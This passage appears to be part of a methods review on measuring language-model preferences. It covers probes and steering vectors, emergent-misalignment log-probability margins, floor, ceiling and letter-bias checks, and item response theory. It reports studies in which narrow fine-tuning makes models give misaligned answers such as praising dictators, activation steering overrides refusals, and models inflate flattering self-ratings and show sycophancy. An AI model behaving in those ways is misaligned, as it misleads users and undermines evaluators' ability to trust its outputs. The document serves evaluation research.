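where z is the log-odds between the letters. It is 1 without letter bias but only 0.20 when |z| is 2.2. The other test added a third investment that was worse than both of the original two. The log-odds between the original pair should have stayed the same, but they often moved.

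The order of the options by value was thus much more stable than the strength of preference between them, which resembles how exchange rates shift across contexts. A model can satisfy transitivity fairly easily here by comparing two numbers consistently, but it can't do this when choosing between vaguely described states of the world.

### Reading and changing a preference inside the model

Internal evidence is more persuasive when researchers can use it to change a choice. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities to the task choices of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, and trained linear probes to predict them from the activations for a single task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On tasks from a topic left out of training, the correlations were 0.83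 and 0.87.

A single task has no answer letter and no competing option, so a preference for the letter A can't directly produce these predictions. The probes could still have relied on the task's topic. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second set of probes on a text-encoding model, which represents a task's content but not the tested model's response to it. The original probes predicted the utilities better.

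By default, Gemma's probe scored harmless tasks 4.52 points above matched harmful ones. When Gemma was prompted to act as an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points above the harmless ones. The text-encoder probe still scored the harmless tasks higher, so the reversal did not come simply from the words in the conversation.

The researchers then altered Gemma's activations while it chose between two tasks. They added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, testing both option orders. As they varied the strength and sign of the change, the probability of choosing the first of these tasks rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the probe found something that influences choices, whether or not the fitted ranking is transitive.

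Floor and ceiling effects appeared even in this experiment. When the researchers changed the value of only one of two harmless tasks, lowering it could completely reverse the choice, but raising it had little effect. They suggest that Gemma already assigned a high value to most ordinary tasks, which left little room to raise it.

The same direction also influenced choices under six other personas, moving the average probability from about 0.05 to 0.95. Prediction transferred less well: the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's utilities and 0.24 with the predictions of the assistant's probe. The positive correlation suggests that the probe captured more than the assistant's preferences, but its predictions account for only about 6% of the variation. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the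 representation as "largely shared across personas". The preprint's wording, that some preference information transfers, fits this result better.

It is also uncertain what the direction represents. It separates true statements from false ones, and adding it can override refusals of harmful requests, so it may encode a general sense that something is good or appropriate in the current role. The study supports the claim that forced choices can measure a real influence on behaviour in a large model. It does not yet show whether that influence grows with size, because the researchers altered choices in only the smaller of the two models, which still has 27 billion parameters. Repeating the experiment on models with one to eight billion parameters would test the objection more directly. If a direction reliably controlled the choices of a small model whose unaltered answers looked random, that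 apparent randomness would no longer be good evidence that the model lacked preferences.

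## When log-probability margins move but written behaviour does not

Gilg and colleagues changed which tasks a model chose by altering its activations, but other interventions change log-probabilities by a large amount with no matching change in what the model writes. Some of the clearest examples come from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or reckless medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. A model trained on insecure code may praise dictators, but the effect largely disappears if the training data present the same code as material for a security course.

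### A margin between complete answers

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this effect with a margin, the log-probability of one complete written answer minus that of a contrasting one. The paper is a single-author preprint, and all its measurements come from one model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The average margin over n pairs of answers is

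M = (1/n) Σᵢ [log p(mᵢ | qᵢ) − log p(aᵢ | qᵢ)]

where mᵢ is a misaligned answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ is an aligned answer of similar length. As in full-text scoring, the tester supplies both answers and adds up the log-probabilities of their tokens. Nadaf used 195 pairs covering 75 questions. Before fine-tuning, M was −79.4 nats, so the model favoured the aligned answers on average, but single pairs ranged from −328 to 133.

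Nadaf also had the model write its own answers, which a judge model scored from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold keeps garbled text from counting as misaligned.

The margin was the main measure partly because the judge's scores were coarse. Across 2,100 answers from one set of fine-tuned models, the alignment scores took only ten values, and more than four fifths of the scores were 20 or 30. Since 20 counts as misaligned and 30 does not, the misalignment rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave a 20 rather than a 30. The margin is also differentiable, so a researcher can calculate how a small change to the model's parameters would affect it, which is impossible with a count of misaligned answers.

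### Near the floor of the judged rate

Nadaf fine-tuned one copy of the model on insecure code and another on the educational version, then collected 400 answers to eight standard questions from each.

| Training | Answers judged misaligned | Change in margin after 375 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Insecure code | 1.8–5.2% | +39.5 nats |
| Educational version | 4.5–8.0% | +35.0 nats |

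The educational version had a higher judged rate of misalignment than the insecure code, which reverses the order that defines emergent misalignment. This is weak evidence that the educational version is worse, because no model gave a misaligned answer to three of the eight questions, and one question dominated the results. The margins are in the expected order, but the educational version raised them 89% as much as the insecure code did.

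A log-probability margin can change even when no practical sample of answers would show a difference. If none of 400 answers is judged misaligned, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%, even if the answers are independent. Below that rate, a sample of this size can't distinguish a model that is close to misbehaving from one that is not. If the log-probability of a long misaligned answer rises from −300 to −260, the answer becomes about 10¹⁷ times as likely and the margin includes the whole change, but the model will still practically never write that exact answer.

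What users see depends on the total probability of all misaligned answers:

misaligned rate = Σ p(y | q), summed over every answer y that the judge would class as misaligned

The margin measures the probability of only one misaligned answer per pair. That probability can rise because the model now favours the answer's phrasing, while the total probability of misaligned answers stays the same or falls. In Nadaf's models, M was about −40 after training, so they still favoured the aligned answers on average. This doesn't give the rate of misaligned answers either, since a model can write one that is not among the 195.

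Nadaf also calculated how the first training step would move the margin. For 69% of the questions, the step on insecure code raised it more than the step on the educational version. Both versions use the same code, so this is reasonable evidence that the code's stated purpose matters. But a step on ordinary, well-behaved chat raised the margin more than either. A rise in the margin is therefore a sign of bad training data only if it exceeds the rise after closely matched harmless data.

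### Reporting the two halves

A margin can rise because the misaligned answers become more likely, because the aligned ones become less likely, or because both change in the same direction by different amounts. Another of Nadaf's experiments shows how much this can matter. Nadaf trained one model on bad examples from four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code), made a second by training a separate model on each subject and adding their parameter changes together, and trained a third on the same amount of harmless text from four subjects. The margins below and the harmless model's figure for aligned answers are calculated from the published results.

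| Training | Misaligned answers | Aligned answers | Margin | Judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data, one model | +128.2 | +83.9 | +44.3 | 26.9% |
| Harmless data, one model | +115.2 | +77.2 | +38.0 | 1.0% |
| Bad data, four models combined | +115.6 | +62.1 | +53.5 | – |

Training on the harmless text raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 115 nats, about 90% of the rise from the bad data. But the judge classed 1.0% of answers from the model trained on harmless text as misaligned, compared with 26.9% for the model trained on bad data. The 95% intervals for these two rates do not overlap, so this is stronger evidence than the code experiment that a margin can move without a comparable change in behaviour.

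Using only the misaligned half of the margin instead of the full margin also reverses a conclusion. Training one model on all four subjects had a larger effect than combining four models when measured by the misaligned answers alone, by 12.6 nats, but a smaller effect when measured by the full margin, by 9.2 nats. Nadaf chose the misaligned half as the main measure before running the experiment, so it was not picked to suit the result. The paper leaves open why the aligned answers also became more likely.

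### Length, style and sharpness

Answer length can affect a margin because each answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose fine-tuning makes every token 0.1 nats more likely in both answers. If the misaligned answer has 120 tokens and the aligned one has 100, the margin in favour of the misaligned answer rises by 2 nats, even though the change has nothing to do with alignment. Nadaf matched the lengths for this reason.

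Answers matched for length can still differ in style. If the aligned answers contain more caveats than the misaligned ones, training on blunt but harmless text can raise the margin. Nadaf reduced this risk by drawing both answers in each pair from the same pool, written by three models that were already misaligned, but all the answers may then share those models' general style. Fine-tuning that moves a model towards short, direct advice could then raise both halves. This would fit the table, but Nadaf did not establish that it happened.

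M may also have risen because fine-tuning made the model's probabilities less extreme. If this halved every margin, M would go from −79.4 to −39.7, a rise almost identical to the one after training on insecure code. A tester can check for this by comparing each pair's change with its starting margin, since negative margins should rise and positive ones should fall.

### Preference and generation in three smaller models

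Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured preferences and written answers separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. To allow for length, they divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens:

S = log p(m | q) / |m| − log p(a | q) / |a|

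Here |m| and |a| are the numbers of tokens in the misaligned and aligned answers. The change in S from the original model shows how fine-tuning affected the model's relative support for the two answers. Haseeb and Tahir say this change does not directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned answers, so they also sampled replies and had a judge model score them.

| Measure | Medical | Financial | Sports |
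|---|---|---|---|
| Change in S, 50 pairs | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Change in S, 10 other pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| Misaligned replies, 168 questions | 26.8% | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Average S, nine test questions | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned replies, same nine questions | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |

All three models became more favourable to misaligned answers and wrote many misaligned replies, and the financial model comes first on every row. The medical model's preference shifted more than the sports model's on the 50 pairs, but it wrote slightly fewer misaligned replies. One possible cause is that the medical model wrote all the paired answers, which may favour its own way of writing. On the ten other pairs, the three models' shifts are almost the same, although their rates of misaligned replies on the 168 questions differ by up to 7.7 points.

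S does not convert neatly into a rate. The last two rows fit the rule that log-odds of zero correspond to a probability of one half, but only by coincidence. The odds for a given S depend on answer length. An S of −0.1 amounts to odds of about 1 to 2.7 between two ten-token answers, but 1 to 22,000 between two 100-token answers. The average also hides large differences between questions, since the medical model's S ranges from −0.33 to 0.62. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that the model is indifferent, just as a chance-level score on a two-option test doesn't.

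Dividing by length can make a large change in behaviour look small when a few tokens determine the rest of the answer. Suppose a 4-nat change in the margin at the first token raises the probability of complying with a harmful request from 2% to 53%. In a 100-token answer, that change moves the average margin by only 0.04 nats per token.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of selected attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, with the output of the same heads in the original model. Replacing five heads reduced misaligned replies on the nine questions by 16.0 percentage points in the medical model, 38.2 in the financial model and 30.6 in the sports model. In a separate test, replacing the three heads that all the models had in common lowered S by 0.057, 0.120 and 0.100 respectively. Both reductions were largest in the financial model and smallest in the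 medical model, which suggests that changes in S can help predict which interventions will alter behaviour. But the two tests replaced different sets of heads, and three models are too few to establish a relationship.

### Steering the answer letters

Contrastive activation addition is a common steering method that uses two-option questions. Researchers record the model's activations at the answer letter, once for the answer that shows a trait and once for the other answer. The steering vector is the difference between these activations, averaged over the questions. Researchers then multiply the vector by a strength λ and add it to the activations when the model answers new questions.

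Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied this method to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 sets of questions, most of them from the persona questions written for Perez and colleagues. They measured the log-odds of the answer that matched the trait at steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector pushes the answer in the intended direction.

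Slopes varied widely between questions about the same trait. In several sets, the vector moved the log-odds the wrong way on almost half of the questions, although the average slope could still be positive. The sign of a slope does not show whether the chosen answer changes. For example, if the log-odds start at 5 and the slope is −0.2, the model keeps its answer at every strength tested.

A probability already near 1 has little room to rise, which can look like resistance to steering. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids this mistake. A vector that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises one of 0.9975 only to 0.9997.

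Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was A, others when it was B, and on many persona questions it also mattered whether that answer was Yes or No. The vector itself pushes towards a letter, which affects the slope. Ordinary letter bias, a constant preference for A, cannot do this because it shifts the log-odds equally at every strength.

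Suppose a vector's effect on content has a slope of 0.5 and its effect on the letter A has a slope of 1.0. The total slope is 1.5 when A is the matching answer and −0.5 when B is. If B is the matching answer on half of the questions, the vector will seem to fail on that half, even though its effect on content is constant. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters across each set, which removes the letter effect from the average but not from individual questions. Measuring each question in both orders and averaging the two slopes would recover 0.5, provided the effects add.

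Labels explained much of the variation in some sets and little in others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers the further explanation that steering works better when the activation differences for individual questions point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer form clearly separate groups. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of the questions well.

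Tan and colleagues treat their multiple-choice results as informative about free text because earlier research found that the two generally correlate. They also cite evidence that a reply beginning with A or B usually goes on to support that option. This evidence addresses mismatches between the scored letter and the written answer, but not whether the vector works when the prompt offers no letters. They list the multiple-choice format as a limitation.

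### Steering without options

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people change it, and asked whether it authorized a change to a more formal tone. Given two options, the model chose the one that authorized the change, but when asked without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. This single example shows that the result can depend on the question's format, but not how often it does.

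Pres and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions for each of three subjects, with GPT-4 writing answers that either displayed the behaviour or opposed it. They measured how steering changed the likelihood of each kind of answer separately, on a rescaled metric. On the quarter of answers where the original model was least favourable to the behaviour, steering towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, lowered the matching answers by 0.02 and the opposing ones by 0.05. The margin between the two would have risen by 0.03 and looked like a modest success, even though steering had made myopic answers less likely.

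Pres and colleagues conclude that some steering methods work less well than previous studies reported. However, their main test still scores fixed answers written by another model. This test is closer to open-ended use than a choice between two letters, but it has the same weakness as Nadaf's margin because it measures how likely particular texts are instead of what the steered model would write.

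Later work has scored the written replies. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a judge model to do this, arguing that constrained multiple-choice tests do not represent real use. It also notes that a free reply has no single token from which to build the steering vector, so researchers must choose whether to use the activations before the reply, at its end or averaged over all of it. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering fails to express some traits effectively and that success on one kind of task does not always carry over to another.

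The most direct comparison comes from *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which tests seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the steering layer and strength on one set of two-option questions and tested them on another. On the new questions, steering moved the average rescaled probability by 0.124 in the intended direction, almost the same as on the first set, while random vectors of equal size had practically no effect. The effect on two-option questions was therefore repeatable and specific to the steering vectors.

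For three of the behaviours, Raj also collected free-form replies to 24 prompts per behaviour. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without being told which replies came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

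Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering towards refusal did not increase it, and a ceiling effect is unlikely to be the reason because the unsteered score was 1.38 points below the maximum. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, perhaps because any large change to the activations makes replies less accurate. The judge's scores have not been validated against human ratings. Raj also excluded 12 of the 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one reply in each never ended, so the table leaves out some of the most disrupted behaviour.

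Written replies can also fail to show a real change. In another example from Pres and colleagues, the model completed a sentence about choosing between a new car now and a better one in a year. After steering towards myopia, it still wrote that it preferred the "latter" option, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "immediate", "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 0.55. None of those three words was among the ten most likely continuations before steering.

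Raj generated every reply by taking the most likely token at each step, which would miss a shift like this one. Sampling several replies to each prompt at temperature 1 would show how often the steered behaviour appears in text, and some of the apparent failures on refusal and hallucination might then be smaller.

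## How to test an evaluation for floors, ceilings and letter bias

A score near either end of its scale can hide the effect of a persona as easily as the effect of a steering vector. A persona effect is the change in a model's log-odds on a question when one stated attribute of the persona changes, such as its age or its attitude to risk. In three invented models, changing one attribute adds exactly 1 to the log-odds. The small model has a weak preference (0.5) and a strong letter bias (3), the neutral model has neither, and the large model has a strong preference (4) and a slight letter bias (0.2). Averaging the probabilities from both option orders gives these scores.

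| Model | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.523 | 0.586 | 0.06 |
| Neutral | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.23 |
| Large | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.01 |

The attribute appears to affect the neutral model 20 times as much as the large one. The large model has almost no headroom (the distance between its baseline score and the top of the scale). The small model's letter bias keeps its average close to one half. Recording only the preferred label would be worse, because the small model would score 50% both times and the large model would score 100% both times.

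Eight checks can expose such distortions. Their order matters, since a failure at an early step makes the later results hard to interpret.

### Label mass and option order

The first step is to measure label mass for every model, with and without the persona. A talkative persona may open with a remark instead of a letter, which could lower label mass in the condition of interest. Smaller effects require higher label mass. If label mass is 0.95 in both conditions, the tester can't be sure that a change of five points or less would also appear in written replies. When label mass is too low, the next step is to supply the start of the reply and test again. If that doesn't help, the tester should score the written replies instead.

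The next step is to ask each question with the options in both orders. If preference and letter bias add together, the average of an option's log-odds in the two orders gives the preference, and half their difference gives the bias.

| Model | Log-odds in the two orders, before | Log-odds in the two orders, after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.5 and −2.5 | 4.5 and −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
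| Neutral | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large | 4.2 and 3.8 | 5.2 and 4.8 | 4 | 5 |

The average rises by 1 in all three models, matching their equal effects. With 20 sampled answers in each order instead, the small model's change of 0.06 in probability would have a standard error of about 0.057, so most experiments of that size would not detect it.

The letter bias should be the same before and after, as it is in this example. If it changes, either the persona has also altered the bias or the two quantities do not simply add. Offering the same option under both letters, as Buchanan and Foster did, gives a separate estimate of the bias. If that estimate differs greatly from half the difference between the orders, the evaluator should report the two orders separately instead of averaging them. If the model is position-locked and the interface returns only text, the evaluator should report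 how often the model chose each letter in each order, and should not describe the model as neutral.

### How the items are distributed

A plot of item-level log-odds shows how the persona's effect varies across items, which an average hides. The horizontal axis shows each item's log-odds without the persona and the vertical axis shows its log-odds with the persona, both averaged over the two orders. If the persona adds 1 to every item's log-odds, the points lie one unit above the diagonal. A line steeper than the diagonal means that the persona made the model's preferences more extreme in both directions, so the average effect depends on which items the test contains. A line shallower than the diagonal is weaker evidence that the persona made preferences less extreme, because random error in the baseline readings also flattens the line. If the points form two separate groups, the groups should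 be reported separately, because the average describes neither.

The next step is to count the items with probabilities near 0, 0.5 and 1. For the two ends, one published cut-off comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026), which compared 11 models' questionnaire answers about themselves with their behaviour in four tasks. The paper counted a score as being at the floor or ceiling if it was within 0.5% of the boundary. On a probability scale, this rule would flag values below 0.005 and above 0.995. It would not flag the large model's 0.982, even though the scale hides nearly all of the persona effect.

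The product p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option, is a useful guide to floors and ceilings because it is approximately the change in probability per unit of log-odds. It falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.018 at 0.982. Flagging items where the product is below 0.05 would catch probabilities below about 0.05 or above about 0.95. For these items, the log-odds are more informative than the probabilities. A tester who has only sampled answers, not log-probabilities, needs items where the choice between the options is closer.

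A reasonable band for the middle of the scale is 0.45 to 0.55, or log-odds within 0.2 of zero. Comparing the two option orders shows which scores in this band come from letter bias. This comparison can't separate indifference from a failure to understand the question, so the next check is needed to tell them apart.

### Personas that should move the answer

One test gives each model two personas, one that should push the answer up and one that should push it down. For a choice between investments, these could be a reckless gambler and an anxious saver. If neither persona changes the model's answer to an item, that item can't reveal a subtler persona effect in that model. If only one does, the item may be near a floor or ceiling, or the model may not be adopting one of the roles.

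Results from Kocielnik and colleagues show why both directions matter. In their sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, read an opposing opinion and answered again. The score was how often it changed its answer. When a questionnaire about exercising independent judgement came earlier in the conversation, 99.7% of scores were at the floor. When the questionnaire was about deferring to others when uncertain, scores ranged from 0 to 100%. A tester who used only the first questionnaire could have concluded that the models never change their answers.

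Removing an item only for the models that fail this check would give different models different tests, so it is better to remove the item for every model and report results for both the full and reduced sets. The reduced set may favour simple items that the smallest model can follow, so it shouldn't replace the full set.

### Rewording, negation and written answers

Ask each item in several wordings and calculate the persona effect separately for each. If its sign depends on the wording, the average is not a reliable estimate of a single effect. Negated items test for a different problem, the tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes. For example, a tester can ask whether the model would accept a risky investment and whether it would refuse one. Let z₁ and z₂ be the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" on the two questions. If a preference v for accepting the investment and a tendency g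 to say yes add together, then

z₁ = g + v and z₂ = g − v

Half the difference gives the preference, and half the sum gives the tendency to agree. Factual questions with the same grammar can test whether a model misreads the negation, and models that fail them should not receive a score from the negated items.

The seventh check compares the scored answers with complete written replies, which the tester should collect in new conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' stated intentions about deferring to others correlated with their behaviour at 0.47 within one conversation, but at −0.07 across separate conversations. In a task on honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Agreement within one conversation can therefore come from a model following its own earlier answers. Personas made the models' questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did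 not make their behaviour match those answers. If written behaviour doesn't match the scored answers, the claim should cover only which option the model picks in the test.

Finally, evaluators should report both probabilities and log-odds. The log-odds show that the three invented models responded equally, and the probabilities show how much difference the response would make to users. For the large model, the rise from 0.982 to 0.993 means that the probability of the other answer falls from 1.8% to 0.7%. This matters if the other answer is a harmful action and the model faces the choice thousands of times a day.

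Few of the cut-offs in this procedure have a firm basis. Once the tester has chosen an effect size, they can calculate the label mass a test needs, whereas a fixed minimum such as 0.9 would be a convention. For sampled answers, the tester can also calculate how often an indifferent model would appear position-locked by chance. Kocielnik and colleagues published the 0.5% margin but did not derive it from any error rate. The band from 0.45 to 0.55 and the limit of 0.05 for p(1 − p) are conventions, so a tester should choose them before seeing the results and check whether the conclusion holds for other values.

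### What the checks miss when sharpness differs

Equal changes in log-odds do not always mean equal effects. Suppose the large model is twice as sharp as the small one, so that its log-odds are twice as large for the same underlying preferences. On the small model's scale, the large model's preference would then be 2 instead of 4, and its persona effect would be 0.5 instead of 1. Swapping the options can't reveal the difference in sharpness, because sharpness multiplies the preference, the letter bias and the persona effect by the same factor.

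*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) explains that when people take a test, their answers alone do not fix the zero point or the unit of the ability scale, so both have to come from outside the data. A language model's log-odds have a natural zero, where the options are equally likely, but their unit is uncertain because their size also depends on the sharpness of the model's probabilities.

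The range of log-odds that the control personas produce in each model can serve as the unit for measuring persona effects. Suppose this range is −2 to 3 for the small model and −1 to 9 for the large model. A persona effect of 1 in log-odds is then 20% of the small model's range but 10% of the large model's.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applies a similar correction to probes of a model's activations. In one experiment, new data reduced a probe's R², the share of variation it explained, from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the score from simple inputs alone rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the gap between those two reference points, the probe's performance rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² was not evidence that the model's internal representation had become worse.

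The comparison with personas is only an analogy, because Garg could calculate both reference points exactly in that experiment, while reference points from control personas are less certain. If a small model only half understands the control personas, the range between them will be short, and every other persona effect will look large relative to it. Reporting the raw effect alongside the ratio lets readers see whether a conclusion depends on the correction.

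### Diagnostics for a whole set of scores

Kocielnik and colleagues combined their floor and ceiling counts with three other statistics: the share of the possible range that the scores covered, the intraclass correlation (which here indicates how consistently the models kept the same ranking across conditions), and η² (the share of the variation in scores that lies between models). The scores came from sampled answers, but a tester can calculate the same statistics from rescaled probabilities.

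The diagnostics showed a clear ceiling in one trait, openness. When 11 models each answered as 30 personas, 48.2% of the openness scores were at the ceiling, so they could not have shown any further increase. No trait had scores at the floor.

The other statistics can be falsely reassuring. In separate conversations, sycophancy scores covered 100% of the range, but 45.8% were at the floor and the other 54.2% were at the ceiling. There were five scores for each combination of model and persona, so each was probably a single yes-or-no result, which can only be 0 or 100%. In a test of stereotyping, the intraclass correlation was 0.98, meaning the models kept nearly the same order, but η² was 0.04, meaning differences between models accounted for only 4% of the variation. A comparison of model sizes needs both figures, because models can rank consistently even when the differences between them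 are very small.

### Tobit models for scores that stop at a limit

Some scores reach their limit exactly. A rating on a five-point scale can't exceed 5, and 20 sampled answers can't contain more than 20 choices of A. Statisticians call such scores censored, because a score at the limit shows only that the underlying value is at least that high. The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, assumes an underlying value y* that continues past the limit U:

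y* = β₀ + β₁x + ε, and the recorded score is y = min(y*, U)

Here x is 1 with the persona and 0 without it, β₁ is the persona effect on the underlying scale, and ε is a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. To fit the model, software finds the values of β₀, β₁ and σ that make the data most likely. A score below the limit contributes the usual normal density. A score at the limit contributes the probability that the underlying value is at or beyond it:

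1 − Φ((U − β₀ − β₁x) / σ)

Suppose the scale ends at 5, σ is 1 and the persona raises the underlying average by 1. If that average goes from 3 to 4, the average recorded score rises by 0.93. If it goes from 4.8 to 5.8, the recorded average rises by only 0.39, but the share of scores at 5 rises from 42% to 79%. A Tobit model uses this share and the spread of the remaining scores to estimate the full effect of 1.

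The estimate assumes that the hidden values continue in the same bell curve, which the data can't confirm. If all scores are at the limit in both conditions, the model can't estimate the effect. A finer scale preserves more information. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used sliders from 0 to 100 to reduce ceiling effects in a survey experiment on people. Sliders can separate people who would all have ticked the top box, but they don't extend the scale.

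Probabilities read directly from a language model approach 0 and 1 without reaching them, so converting them to log-odds is enough and a Tobit model is unsuitable. Some commercial interfaces list only the most likely tokens. A Tobit model is appropriate there, because the tester can treat the log-odds as censored when one label is missing from the list.

### Item response theory

An average score depends on which items are in the test. Item response theory estimates the items' properties and the models' positions together, so that a tester can separate a strong disposition from a set of easy items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted such a model to the answers of 114 language models on seven benchmarks. The probability that model m gives the answer in the key to item i is

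P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θₘ − δᵢ)))

θₘ is the model's position, and δᵢ is the item's difficulty. The slope aᵢ determines how clearly the item separates models near that difficulty, and cᵢ and dᵢ are the item's floor and ceiling. Kearns used a similar curve with model size in place of θₘ.

In a preference test, θ would be the strength of a disposition, and δ would be the strength at which a model is equally likely to choose either option. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, an item provides the following information about a model's position, if the tester records only the chosen option:

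a² × p(1 − p)

If slopes are equal, about 14 items with a probability of 0.982 provide as much information as one item at 0.5. Items that all models answer alike provide no information about how the models differ. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items, 8% of their total, before fitting the model.

Item ceilings can also help identify faulty questions. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with its ceiling, d, fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. Fixing d at 0 gives a better fit when stronger models are less likely to give the answer in the key. Of the 200 items where it improved the fit most, 95% had a wrong label, according to a check in which GPT-5.4 combined the verdicts of several strong models. Similarly, a persona question may have a reversed key if its marked answer becomes less common as the marked answers to the other questions become more common.

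A model's position from item response theory depends on the other models in the analysis. Adding the same number to every position and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale if the slopes are adjusted to match. Land and Bikel therefore steered the average position towards 0 and the standard deviation towards 1. In simulations, Choi put the same 200 examinees into increasingly able groups and re-estimated the items each time. The examinees' true abilities stayed fixed, but their estimated abilities shifted by 71% of the spread in scores. To compare a new large model with older ones, a tester should keep the original item estimates fixed, so that adding the new model doesn't change the older models' positions.

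### Identical answers stay identical

None of these methods can distinguish between models with identical recorded answers. Choi showed this in simulations where the examinees became more able from one condition to the next while the test stayed the same. The simulations used an ordinary scale, which has no upper limit, and a newer one that runs from 0 to 1.

| Perfect scores | Distinct estimates in the top fifth, unlimited scale | Distinct estimates in the top fifth, 0-to-1 scale |
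|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 369 | 368 |
| 7.4% | 113 | 113 |
| 24.7% | 43.3 | 43.3 |

In the last condition, the correlation between true and estimated rank within the top fifth was 0.276 on the unlimited scale and 0.281 on the other scale. Everyone with a perfect score had the same pattern of answers, so neither scale could separate them. The value they receive depends on the estimation method, and in Choi's reanalysis of data from a law school admission test it was 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery.

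For the same reason, a tester who kept only the preferred labels can't undo a ceiling by converting the percentages to log-odds. The original log-probabilities help because they are additional data, but differences in sharpness can still distort the comparison. If the log-probabilities are no longer available, the tester needs new items.

### Items matched for social desirability

Careful design can prevent some ceilings. Many personality questionnaires ask for ratings of flattering statements such as "Respect others", so models that give themselves top marks are hard to distinguish. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, instead paired roughly equally flattering statements about different traits, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure".

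To match the statements for desirability, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each one 30 times on a scale from 1 to 9. On a sample of 100 trait words, both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with published human ratings. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs from 98 statements. It first minimised the largest difference within any pair and then the overall mismatch, while keeping the five traits balanced. The largest difference in the final set was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03.

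Nine models answered as 50 personas with known personality profiles. They rated the 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale, and they also indicated on a seven-point scale which statement in each pair described them better. They did both once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a very good impression. The effect size for each trait was

d = average shift in the trait score / standard deviation of the shifts across personas

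with signs arranged so that a positive value means a more flattering score. Okada and colleagues treated values up to 0.2 as negligible and values above 0.5 as too large to accept. Both cut-offs come from published conventions in psychology, not from evidence about language models.

With separate ratings, scores shifted significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait, and most models' overall effect was above 0.5. Matched pairs reduced the effect in every model, typically to below 0.5, and only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. A test that didn't measure personality at all could also produce small shifts, so the researchers compared the estimated profiles with the intended ones. Most correlations under matched pairs were at least 0.50, which they considered acceptable, although separate ratings often produced higher correlations.

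Part of the difference may come from the number of answers, since each model gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Having fewer answers makes the trait scores noisier, which increases the standard deviation in the formula and reduces d. If each answer is about equally informative, this could lower d by at most 30%, which is too little to explain why nearly all the significant shifts disappeared.

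Okada and colleagues' design can be applied to log-probabilities, but their effect sizes do not transfer directly because they used generated ratings. Matching brings preferences closer to zero, where probabilities have the most room to move. Letter bias also decides the answer most easily there, so a tester who reads letter probabilities should present each matched pair in both orders. Forced choice may also be useful for comparing models. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, found that it captured differences between six models better than ratings did and depended less on temperature.

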